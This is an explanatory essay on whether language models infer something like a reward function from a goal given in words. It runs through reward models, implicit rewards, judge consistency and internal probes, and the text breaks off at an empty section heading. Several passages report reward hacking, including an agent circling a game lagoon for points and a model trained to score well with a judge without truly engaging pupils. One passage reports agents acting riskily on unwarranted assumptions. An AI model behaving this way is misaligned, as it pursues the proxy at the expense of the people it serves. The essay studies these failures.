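# Do language models infer a reward function from a goal stated in words?

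## Reward functions and goals stated in words

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece (a *token*) at a time, and people mostly steer it with ordinary language. For example, a teacher might paste in a lesson on fractions and ask for a version that is "more engaging". The model will usually return something sensible, such as a lesson with shorter paragraphs, a pizza to cut up, and a question in place of a definition, even though the teacher gave no numerical score for any of these changes.

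An engineer with older tools would have had to choose a score first. They could put the lesson on a web page, record how many minutes pupils stay there, and have a program keep changing the lesson to increase that time. Minutes on the page are an *explicit reward*, which is a number that is computed for each outcome and that training or search tries to increase. The teacher's request is a *natural-language goal* and contains no number. The question is whether the model has nevertheless inferred something that plays the same role as an explicit reward.

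### What reinforcement learning does with a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, using numerical feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn raw language models into assistants, introduces it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

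$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that rewards more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away hardly matter, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means a horizon of roughly 100 steps.

At first the thermostat flips the heater at random. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely, tries again, and repeats this many times, in search of the policy with the highest expected return. Nobody has to write down the rule about 70°F. The designer only needs to be able to rate solutions, as Roy points out, and this is why the result can be better than anything the designer could have produced. (In 2016 a program trained partly in this way beat the best human player at Go.)

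The same terms apply to language models with a few changes. The state is the prompt, which in this example is the old lesson plus the teacher's request. The action is the entire reply, and the policy is the model's probabilities over possible replies. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, each reply gets a single reward and ends the episode, so the return equals that reward, with no discounting.

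### Can every goal be written as a reward?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected cumulative sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a preference ordering over possible histories, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a reward function can express such an ordering exactly when the ordering meets five conditions.

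Four of these are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Any two options must be comparable, even if they tie (completeness). Preferences must not run in a circle (transitivity). Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate (independence). If one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two must be exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). The fifth condition, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires that putting the same experience before two histories scales the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience. This allows the reward to depend on the latest experience alone.

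Ordinary goals can break these rules. Suppose a teacher wants the most engaging lesson possible, provided that class time averages no more than 40 minutes. Lesson A takes 40 minutes and rates 6 for engagement, while lesson B takes 50 minutes and rates 8. The teacher prefers A because B is over the limit. Now suppose a daily coin flip chooses between one of these lessons and lesson C, which takes 20 minutes and rates 4. Mixing A with C averages 30 minutes and 5 points. Mixing B with C averages 35 minutes and 6 points, so the teacher now prefers the mix with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that some multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks (roughly, tasks about what an agent could do as well as what it does) can't be expressed by a single-number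 reward that depends only on the latest step. Both groups accept that some goals can't be expressed this way, and they differ mainly on whether to call that a refutation of the reward hypothesis.

Most of this formalism is unnecessary for the fractions lesson. The condition about time doesn't apply, because there is one reply and no later steps. If the teacher could rank every pair of lessons without going in circles, some set of numbers would reproduce the ranking. Even in a less formal treatment, I expect trouble with completeness, the requirement that every pair can be compared. The teacher may be unable to say whether a funny lesson with four exercises is more engaging than a sober one with ten, which is different from calling it a tie. A reward function cannot express that difference because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, it rules out incomparable options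 from the start.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward, such as 7, gets its meaning only from the preference ordering that the whole reward function expresses. Multiplying every lesson's reward by ten, for example, does not change which lesson is best. So the claim that a model has inferred a reward function should not depend on finding a particular number stored inside the model.

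### Why rewards written by hand go wrong

Knowing that a suitable reward exists does not help anyone find it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

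The learning itself worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to a *shaping reward*, a reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make the final goal easier to learn. Here it changed which policy was best. Roy explains that designers miss such problems because they check a reward function against the situations they have in mind, while an agent exploring a large environment ends up in others.

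The game score was a *proxy*, a measure used in place of what people wanted that matched it imperfectly. Minutes on the page is a proxy too. Pupils stay longer on a lesson that interests them, but also on one that confuses them or includes a game unrelated to fractions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and call a reward misspecified when $\tilde r$ fails to preserve the order in which $r^*$ ranks outputs. By that definition, minutes could be a very inaccurate measure of the amount of engagement and still not be misspecified, as long as the better lesson always got more of them. They are misspecified because a confusing lesson that keeps pupils for 14 minutes scores higher than a clear one that keeps them for 11.

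Mild optimisation may never reveal the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for. Wang and colleagues note that early in training, a higher proxy score tends to go with real improvement. Hard optimisation then pushes towards unusual outputs where the two diverge. The result is *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy's score without achieving the goal, or while harming it.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

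Few people could write a formula for "engaging", but most could read two lessons and pick one. A *reward model* is a network trained on many such choices, by people or by other models, to give any response a score. The usual recipe assumes that choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ depends on the gap between their scores:

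$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If the reward model gives the pizza lesson 1.2 and the original lesson 0.2, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the pizza lesson about 73 percent of the time. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88 percent, and a gap of 0 would make it 50 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the annotator's choice. It is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the pizza lesson and about 1.31 if they chose the original, in which case training changes the network's scores more.

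Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Multiplying both by 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the predicted probability from 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. Bradley-Terry scores therefore encode both a ranking and how reliably people would agree with it.

In practice, Lambert explains, developers take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, they trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. That last stage raises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

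$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how much their probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for that difference. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and they do not trust it on text very different from the text they trained it on.

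Developers can also replace the annotators with another language model, a *judge model*, which scores or compares outputs against a description in words, sometimes a detailed list of criteria (a rubric). This costs much less. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting training target as a compressed version of one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. A judge model asked which lesson is more engaging turns the teacher's phrase into a score, but the score is still a proxy, and a model trained hard to raise it can learn to write lessons that score well without engaging the pupils.

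### Today's chat models have already met rewards

The model that the teacher uses has been through two broad kinds of training. *Pretraining* adjusts a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered the same words with two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

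*Post-training* is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to requests. The model is then trained on preferences, often with a reward model as above, and increasingly also by reinforcement learning on *verifiable rewards*, where code checks whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. *Prompting*, as in the teacher's request, differs from these stages because it changes the text the model receives without changing the network.

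When the teacher asks for a more engaging lesson, nobody supplies a numerical reward for that goal, but the model that answers has already been heavily optimised against other scores. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's Llama chat models were all trained on human or AI preferences. DeepSeek R1 was trained on verifiable rewards, then on a mix that included preference reward models. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model, and Lambert reports that the compute spent on post-training has grown dramatically since the method appeared.

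Some of those scores were probably quite close to the goal. Lambert credits preference training with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users now expect. The pizza might therefore come from what the model learned about the word "engaging" in pretraining, or it might be a habit that annotators rewarded and that would have appeared in any rewrite. A good rewrite from a chat model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but comparing it with the same model's rewrite when the phrase is left out of the prompt, or with a base model's rewrite, would help.

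### The claim, and three questions inside it

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, a position paper about systems of many cooperating agents, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that hand-made rewards are becoming obsolete and that objectives in natural language will replace them, because a language model "understands what the language description *means*". Much of their evidence, though, comes from systems that still use a numerical reward: a language model reads a description and writes a reward function as computer code, and a separate agent then trains on that code. The success of these systems is good evidence that a language model can turn words into a useful measure, but little evidence of how a model behaves when it receives the goal itself and nobody computes a measure.

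Su and colleagues also concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models, or the same model given different prompts, may turn the phrase into quite different rewards. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that natural language also underspecifies goals for language models that act as agents, and that these agents have filled the gaps with unwarranted assumptions that led to risky actions.

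The claim examined here is that a language model given a goal only in words infers something like a reward function from them. This is narrower than the claim that reward engineering is ending. It combines three questions, and the answer for a given model could be yes to one and no to another.

To test whether a model interprets the words of a goal correctly, researchers can show it two lessons on fractions and ask which is more engaging. It should choose about as well as experienced teachers can, and for reasons that have to do with pupils. A model that treated exclamation marks as a sign of engagement would fail this test.

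A model might understand the teacher's word well and still prefer lesson A to B, B to C and C to A, or reverse its choice when the teacher writes "livelier" instead. No single *as-if reward*, meaning a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, would then fit its choices.

A model might not act on the scale it uses to rank lessons. It could rank other people's lessons consistently and well, then write one that it would rank near the bottom, because ranking and writing rely on different habits.

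## What it means to say a model has inferred a reward function

Suppose a model writes livelier lessons on fractions whenever a teacher asks for "more engaging" ones. Saying that the model has inferred a reward function could mean any of three things. The weakest claim, which needs no evidence, is that its drafts change as if it were maximizing some reward. A stronger claim is that its comparisons between lessons fit on one scale and stay the same when someone asks again. The strongest is that the network internally represents how engaging a lesson is, and that this representation causes the model to write one lesson rather than another. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it established the others.

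### The as-if reward of a phrase

The objective of preference training, expected reward minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

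Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, which depends only on the prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Normally the reward comes first and the policy follows from it, but the formula also works backwards. Take the model's probabilities without the phrase as the reference, and treat its probabilities with the phrase $g$ as if they were the optimum. The as-if reward of the phrase is then

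$$r_g(x,y) = \beta\left[\log \pi(y|x,g) - \log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt and so can't affect which reply ranks higher.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same rearrangement to train a model on preferred and rejected replies without building a separate reward model. Its reference is usually the model before this training, and the log-ratio is the trained model's *implicit reward*, as Razin, Lin and colleagues explain in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). For the teacher, the log-ratio compares the same network under two different prompts.

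Suppose the model can produce only three drafts of the fractions lesson, and adding "more engaging" changes their probabilities as follows. In the last column, $\beta = 1$.

| Draft | Without the phrase | With the phrase | As-if reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a definition | 0.5 | 0.2 | log 0.4 = −0.92 |
| Opens with a worked example | 0.3 | 0.3 | log 1 = 0 |
| Opens with a pizza to cut up | 0.2 | 0.5 | log 2.5 = +0.92 |

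These rewards make the new probabilities optimal. The expected reward is 0.27 and the penalty is also 0.27, for a net score of 0. If the model ignored the phrase, the penalty would be 0, but the expected reward would be −0.27. If it always wrote the pizza lesson, the reward would be 0.92 and the penalty 1.61, for a net score of −0.69. Doubling both $\beta$ and all the rewards would lead to the same drafts, so the size of the rewards has no meaning until someone chooses $\beta$.

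The as-if reward measures how much the phrase raises or lowers a draft's probability, not how often the model writes that draft. A fourth draft whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.04 would have a reward of 1.39, higher than the pizza lesson's, although the model would still rarely write it. If post-training had made pizza appear in nine drafts out of ten with or without the phrase, the phrase's as-if reward for pizza would be close to zero.

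If we replace "more engaging" with "more flumbic", which means nothing, the probabilities will likely still change a little because the prompt has changed, perhaps to 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. The formula then gives rewards of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.41. Under these rewards, the model's response to "flumbic" is exactly as optimal as its response to "engaging". Even a typing error has an as-if reward, because the formula only requires that the model give every draft some probability in both cases.

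So the drafts for a single prompt can't refute the claim that an as-if reward exists, and its existence doesn't show that the model understands the prompt. The claim becomes testable once a researcher restricts the reward. For example, the scores for "more engaging" should roughly match teachers' rankings, and "livelier" should produce similar scores. If replacing a definition with a question earns a high score in a lesson on fractions, it should usually earn one in a lesson on volcanoes too. An arbitrary reaction to "flumbic" would probably fail these tests.

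### Reading a reward out of next-token prediction

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward function, which they call the *endogenous reward*. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour.

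In their argument, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. In each state the network outputs a number, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits behave like the values of a *Q-function* in reinforcement learning, which gives the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts optimally afterwards. In the "soft" version, the agent also earns a bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping its choices varied, and its optimal policy is exactly a softmax of the Q-values divided by $\alpha$.

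Li and colleagues rewrite the inverse problem in terms of Q. Apart from the factor $\alpha$, the quantity to maximise is then the log-probability of the expert's tokens, which next-token prediction also maximises. If the training text counts as the expert's behaviour, the trained logits solve the inverse problem, and one can read them as Q-values.

A Q-value mixes the reward for the current token with everything that comes later. To isolate the reward, Li and colleagues subtract the value of the next state, a step known as the inverse soft Bellman operator:

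$$r(s_h,a_h) = Q(s_h,a_h) - V(s_{h+1}), \qquad V(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

From the softmax it follows that $Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$, so the reward for one token is

$$r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(a_h|s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Suppose a reply has three tokens with log-probabilities −0.2, −1.0 and −0.5, that $\alpha$ is 1, and that the values of the successive states are 5, 4, 2.5 and, once the reply is over, 0. The token rewards are then 0.8, 0.5 and 2.0, which add up to 3.3. The log-probabilities add up to −1.7, and adding the starting value of 5 also gives 3.3. Every value in between has cancelled, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This is called a telescoping sum, and for a reply of any length it gives

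$$\sum_h r(s_h,a_h) = \alpha \log \pi(y|x) + V(x)$$

The total reward of a reply is thus its log-probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Of two replies to the same prompt, the one the model was more likely to write has the higher endogenous reward. The as-if reward of a phrase is then a draft's score with the phrase in the prompt minus its score without it.

The theorem assumes that the training data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. This assumption is easy to miss in *Generalist Reward Models*, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states it explicitly. The web is full of dull lessons on fractions. The logits encode a reward under which writing such lessons at the usual rate would be optimal, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote them were trying to maximise that reward, let alone engagement.

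The experiments are better evidence than the theorem on whether words can steer such a reward. Li and colleagues used a dataset of paired replies on which people from four fields have different preferences, and scored the replies with the same model under four instructions. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the higher-scoring reply was the one the field preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

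| Instruction | Academic pairs | Business pairs | Literature and art pairs | Entertainment pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

The matching instruction does best in each column, and several mismatched ones do worse than chance. Under the entertainment instruction, for example, the model gave the higher score to the academics' choice in fewer than a third of academic pairs. So the instruction often reversed the ranking, rather than just making a fixed notion of quality more or less accurate. A nonsense phrase would be unlikely to do this in such an orderly way. However, the business and academic instructions differ by only two points on business pairs.

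On RM-Bench, a general test for reward models, reward scores extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified the better reply 70.2 percent of the time. The best of four specially trained reward models reached 70.1 percent. Asking the same Qwen model to judge the replies in words gave accuracies between 44.2 and 64.6 percent. The extracted scores were 84.7 percent accurate on chat, but only 56.7 percent on mathematics and 53.2 percent on code. Li and colleagues also used the reward to train a math-focused language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They point out that repeating the process would not improve the model further, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward that one would extract from it.

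These results do not quite test the formula above, because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that early tokens influence the rest. In the mathematical training the factor was 0.95 per token, so the 50th token counted about 8 percent as much as the first, and the 100th less than 1 percent. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the score is no longer the log-probability plus a prompt term. The experiments support a practical scoring rule that depends heavily on how a reply begins.

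### Why behaviour cannot fix a unique reward

The values that cancel in Li and colleagues' sum are an example of *reward shaping*. In 1999, Ng and colleagues described a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best. It takes any function $\Phi$ that assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. If later rewards are not discounted and every run ends in a state with potential zero, these additions sum to $-\Phi(\text{start})$ whatever the agent does. The bonus targets in CoastRunners lacked this property, since the boat earned new points on every lap. Potential-based bonuses would have summed to zero over any lap that returned the boat to the same state.

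This freedom limits what an observer can learn. One reward might give a point for each clear paragraph as soon as the model finishes it, and another might give all the points at the end of the lesson. The two differ by a potential, the number of clear paragraphs so far, and favour the same lessons, so watching the model write cannot show which one it inferred. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which also recovers token-by-token rewards from demonstrations, therefore describes its result as unique only up to potential-based shaping. This ambiguity remains even if the observer assumes optimal behaviour. A well-known impossibility result shows that far more rewards fit without that assumption.

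Shaping doesn't change the ranking of whole replies to the same prompt, because the shaping terms over a whole reply add up to a constant for each prompt. Token scores are harder to interpret. A high reward on the word "pizza" might mean that the word itself makes the lesson better, or only that the value function dropped at that point.

### Probabilities or a separate scoring head

Even if one accepts the model's probabilities as a reward, they may be a poor one. Razin and colleagues compared two ways of getting a score from the same language model, trained on the same preferences with the same loss. The implicit version computes the score from the probabilities, using the log-ratio above. The explicit version is an ordinary reward model. Its output layer, called the *scoring head*, calculates the score from the *hidden representation*, which is the list of numbers the network has computed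 by the end of the reply.

In the simplest experiment, the models learned to score replies that agreed with a statement higher than replies that disagreed. The scoring head and the implicit reward both did this perfectly on the original wordings. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the replies, the scoring head remained perfect, but the implicit reward ranked nearly all of them in reverse order. It was right about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

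This happens because a softmax divides a fixed total of probability among the possible words, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply makes every other first word, including "Absolutely", less likely. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that a training step that raises the implicit reward of one reply can lower it for another that says the same thing in different words. A scoring head avoids this to the extent that replies with similar meanings have similar hidden representations.

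The effect was smaller on ordinary data. After training on a general chat dataset, scoring heads ranked unseen replies correctly 75 percent of the time and implicit rewards 65 percent, averaged over six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On paraphrased and translated replies, scoring heads were correct 67 percent of the time and implicit rewards 60 percent. Implicit rewards did better in mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, with 72 percent against 62 for scoring heads. Rewards read from probabilities are therefore particularly weak at handling changes in wording, but they don't always do worse than scoring heads.

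The as-if reward of "more engaging" has the same form, but nobody has trained it on preferences, so these percentages don't directly apply to it. It probably also depends on wording to some degree. Two pizza lessons that a teacher would find equally engaging could receive quite different as-if rewards because one begins with "Imagine" and the other with "Picture". A test of what the model understands by "more engaging" should therefore average over several wordings of the same lesson.

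### Do a model's comparisons follow one ordering?

An experiment can refute the claim that a model has a stable ordering, but not the claim that an as-if reward exists. The usual method is to show a judge model two outputs at a time and look for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outputs.

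Most judges do far better than that. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples formed cycles. But eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate leaves a third to a half of the documents with at least one cycle. For one judge's verdicts on fluency, the share was two thirds. In the worst case, Mistral-Small's verdicts on one document formed cycles in 30 percent of triples, more than coin flips would produce on average. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

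Some cycles are harmless, because a judge with a sensible scale will still waver between three lessons that are about equally good. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, produced cycles on 4 percent of instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5 percent when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21 to 23 percent of instructions regardless of how much the three models differed, which is close to having no ordering at all. Some of the cycles came from position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

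If a judge has one score per item and wavers only because of independent noise, and it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time, then it should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this rule by asking seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt. One task asked which of two jokes was funnier, which is about as close to "more engaging" as these tests come. In nearly every case, the models broke the rule by more than noise around a single ordering could explain, and the violations persisted when the wording and order of presentation were fixed.

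Chawla and colleagues argue that such a model switches between several internally consistent orderings. One ordering was enough to account for two models' answers about jokes, while the other five models required the equivalent of 1.6 to 3.5. If the same is true of lessons, a model would write one draft as though "engaging" meant funny and the next as though it meant full of things to do. The teacher sees only one draft, and an average over many could suggest a single meaning that no individual draft follows. But the same method found nearly five orderings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two US cities has more people, which has only one correct ordering, so several orderings can come from patchy knowledge as well as from several tastes.

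Models' moral choices look less consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) compared models' decisions with three statistical accounts of transitive choice, including one that allows for a range of orderings, and found that the decisions often fit no ordinal scale. Human moral judgements have passed tests of this kind. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a single dollar value for each item can account for all of a model's answers about it, and concludes that the answers are not consistent with one another.

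*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted one scale per topic to seven models' choices between outcomes such as policies or numbers of lives saved in different countries. The scales correctly predicted 94.4 percent of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and topic. This accuracy is compatible with the failures above. A scale can get most choices right because most pairs are far apart on it, yet still be systematically wrong about close pairs, which matter when a teacher is choosing between two good drafts.

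Answers that contain no cycles can also be unstable across runs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that shuffles the candidates at random and then answers every question according to the shuffled order. The judge never produces a cycle, but its ranking is arbitrary and would probably change on the next run. In tests on allocating housing to homeless people and on emergency triage, Llama was the most consistent of three models within a run, and Qwen was the most stable across runs. To confirm that a model has a stable ordering of lessons, an experimenter would need to find both properties, and would also want the ordering to stay the same when "more engaging" is replaced with "livelier".

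### Does a model prefer what it writes?

Researchers test whether a model rates what it writes as right by comparing two scores. The *generator* score measures how likely the model is to write an answer, and the *validator* score measures how strongly it favours "Yes" over "No" when asked whether that answer is right.

A model's generated answers can disagree with its own judgments, even on very simple matters. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's small Gemma-2-2B model the words "Olives are a kind of", and the model's most probable next word was "fruit". When asked whether olives are fruit, it answered no. Across a set of questions about categories, the correlation between the model's scores for generating an answer and for judging it correct was 0.76, but much of that came from both scores separating right answers from wrong ones. Among right answers alone it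 was 0.55, and in a test on choosing synonyms it was 0.33.

Part of this gap arises because a generator's probabilities also depend on how common each word is. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a validator should accept both, but a good generator will produce "helium" far more often because it is the more common word. A follow-up paper, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability that the model gives the answer with no prompt, which leaves $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y)$. This has the same form as the as-if reward, with the entire prompt in place of the phrase.

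They tried it on written instructions, such as one to turn a sentence about uncomfortable boots into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Given one reply that followed the instruction and one that didn't, Gemma-2-9B's generator score, based on raw probability, ranked the right one first 57.5 percent of the time. This is barely better than chance, partly because short, generic replies are probable whatever the instruction says. After the subtraction, the figure rose to 81 percent, and the score's correlation with the model's own validator rose from 0.16 to 0.44. On programming tasks, where they used a larger Gemma model, the subtraction helped to separate correct programs from incorrect ones but lowered the correlation with the validator from 0.34 to 0.22.

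For instructions in words, the shift that a prompt causes in a model's probabilities agrees moderately well with the model's explicit judgments. This is better evidence than the mere existence of an as-if reward, because the two scores could have disagreed. But it is a limited guide to the fractions lesson. The tests treated following an instruction as yes or no, whereas engagement comes in degrees. The candidate replies also came from other systems, so the tests don't establish that a model would approve of its own first draft.

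Razin and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that can judge answers it cannot write. They trained a model on puzzles whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. On new puzzles, its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, but the model did not produce a single valid route. The log-ratio measures only how a route's probability has changed relative to the reference model. The probability of a valid route had risen, but from such a low starting point that the rise made no practical difference. Similarly, a model could have an excellent as-if reward for engaging lessons without ever writing an engaging lesson.

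### Internal representations that cause the choice

A model can also have a consistent scale without acting on it. Zhou and Ackerman used each model's own fitted scale to choose incentives. The model wrote an essay, a grant abstract, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and the prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Half of the prompts named an outcome from the top third of the model's scale, and half named one from the bottom third. A panel of three judge models then compared the entries without seeing the promises. Over 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

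The models were able to write better. Urging them to do their best produced the winning entry 76.8 percent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 percent of the time. Promising to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse. But promising outcomes the models ranked higher did not improve it, even though the ranking predicted their choices almost perfectly. A model's sense of "engaging" may still affect its writing, because engagement is part of the task and the promised outcomes were not. But a scale's close fit to a model's choices is not evidence that the scale guides anything else the model does.

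Looking inside the network is a more direct test. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Mazeika and colleagues, who in 2025 developed the fitting method that Zhou and Ackerman used, found that linear probes could predict the fitted scores from activations, more accurately in larger models. Razin and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with paraphrases. They took the boundary that best separated agreeing from disagreeing replies in the activations for the original wordings, and applied it to the paraphrases. It classified all of them correctly in chat-trained models and about 97 percent in base models. The activations contain information about a reply's meaning, not just its words, even where the model's probabilities do not reflect that meaning.

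A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Steering* tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing, then observes what changes. Researchers have made chat models more or less sycophantic in this way, so a single direction can control a broad manner of replying. Bigelow and colleagues (2025) use one mathematical model to describe both steering and learning from examples in a prompt, in which both act on the same hidden variable. If they are right, adding "more engaging" to the prompt could change the same variable as adding a suitable vector to the activations.

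For the fractions lesson, a convincing experiment would start with a direction that predicts how engaging lessons are, including lessons on subjects not used to find it. Adding the phrase to the prompt should move the activations along that direction. Adding the direction without the phrase should make the pizza draft more likely, and should also change which of two finished lessons the model rates as more engaging. The most demanding step is to remove the direction while keeping the phrase in the prompt. If the model still wrote about pizza as often as before, the direction would be a by-product of reading the word "engaging" and not the cause of the lesson. If the model stopped writing about pizza but also began misspelling words, the experiment would have damaged the model in general, and the result wouldn't show whether the direction caused the lesson.

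## The argument that pretraining teaches what vague goals mean

If a direction inside the network does make lessons livelier, some stage of training must have produced it. Pretraining never scored a lesson for engagement, because its only target was the next token. The main argument that pretraining taught the model what "engaging" means anyway has four premises:

1. People wrote much of the training text in pursuit of some goal, and much of it describes or rates such attempts, as when a teacher reports that a worksheet sent the class to sleep.
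2. A network predicts this text better if it keeps track of what the writer was trying to do.
3. A goal phrase in the prompt selects the matching kind of writer.
4. The text that follows therefore serves the goal.

Most of this argument comes from Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). The paper describes a person with certain beliefs and desires who forms an intention to communicate something, and then writes. The network is given only the writing. But if a text has just announced that rutabagas are sentient, the network has to model, at least roughly, what else a person who believes that would say in order to predict the next sentence, even though hardly anyone believes it. Andreas admits that this account is simplified, since some text has no particular intention behind it and computer programs generate some of it.

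### How well the premises hold up

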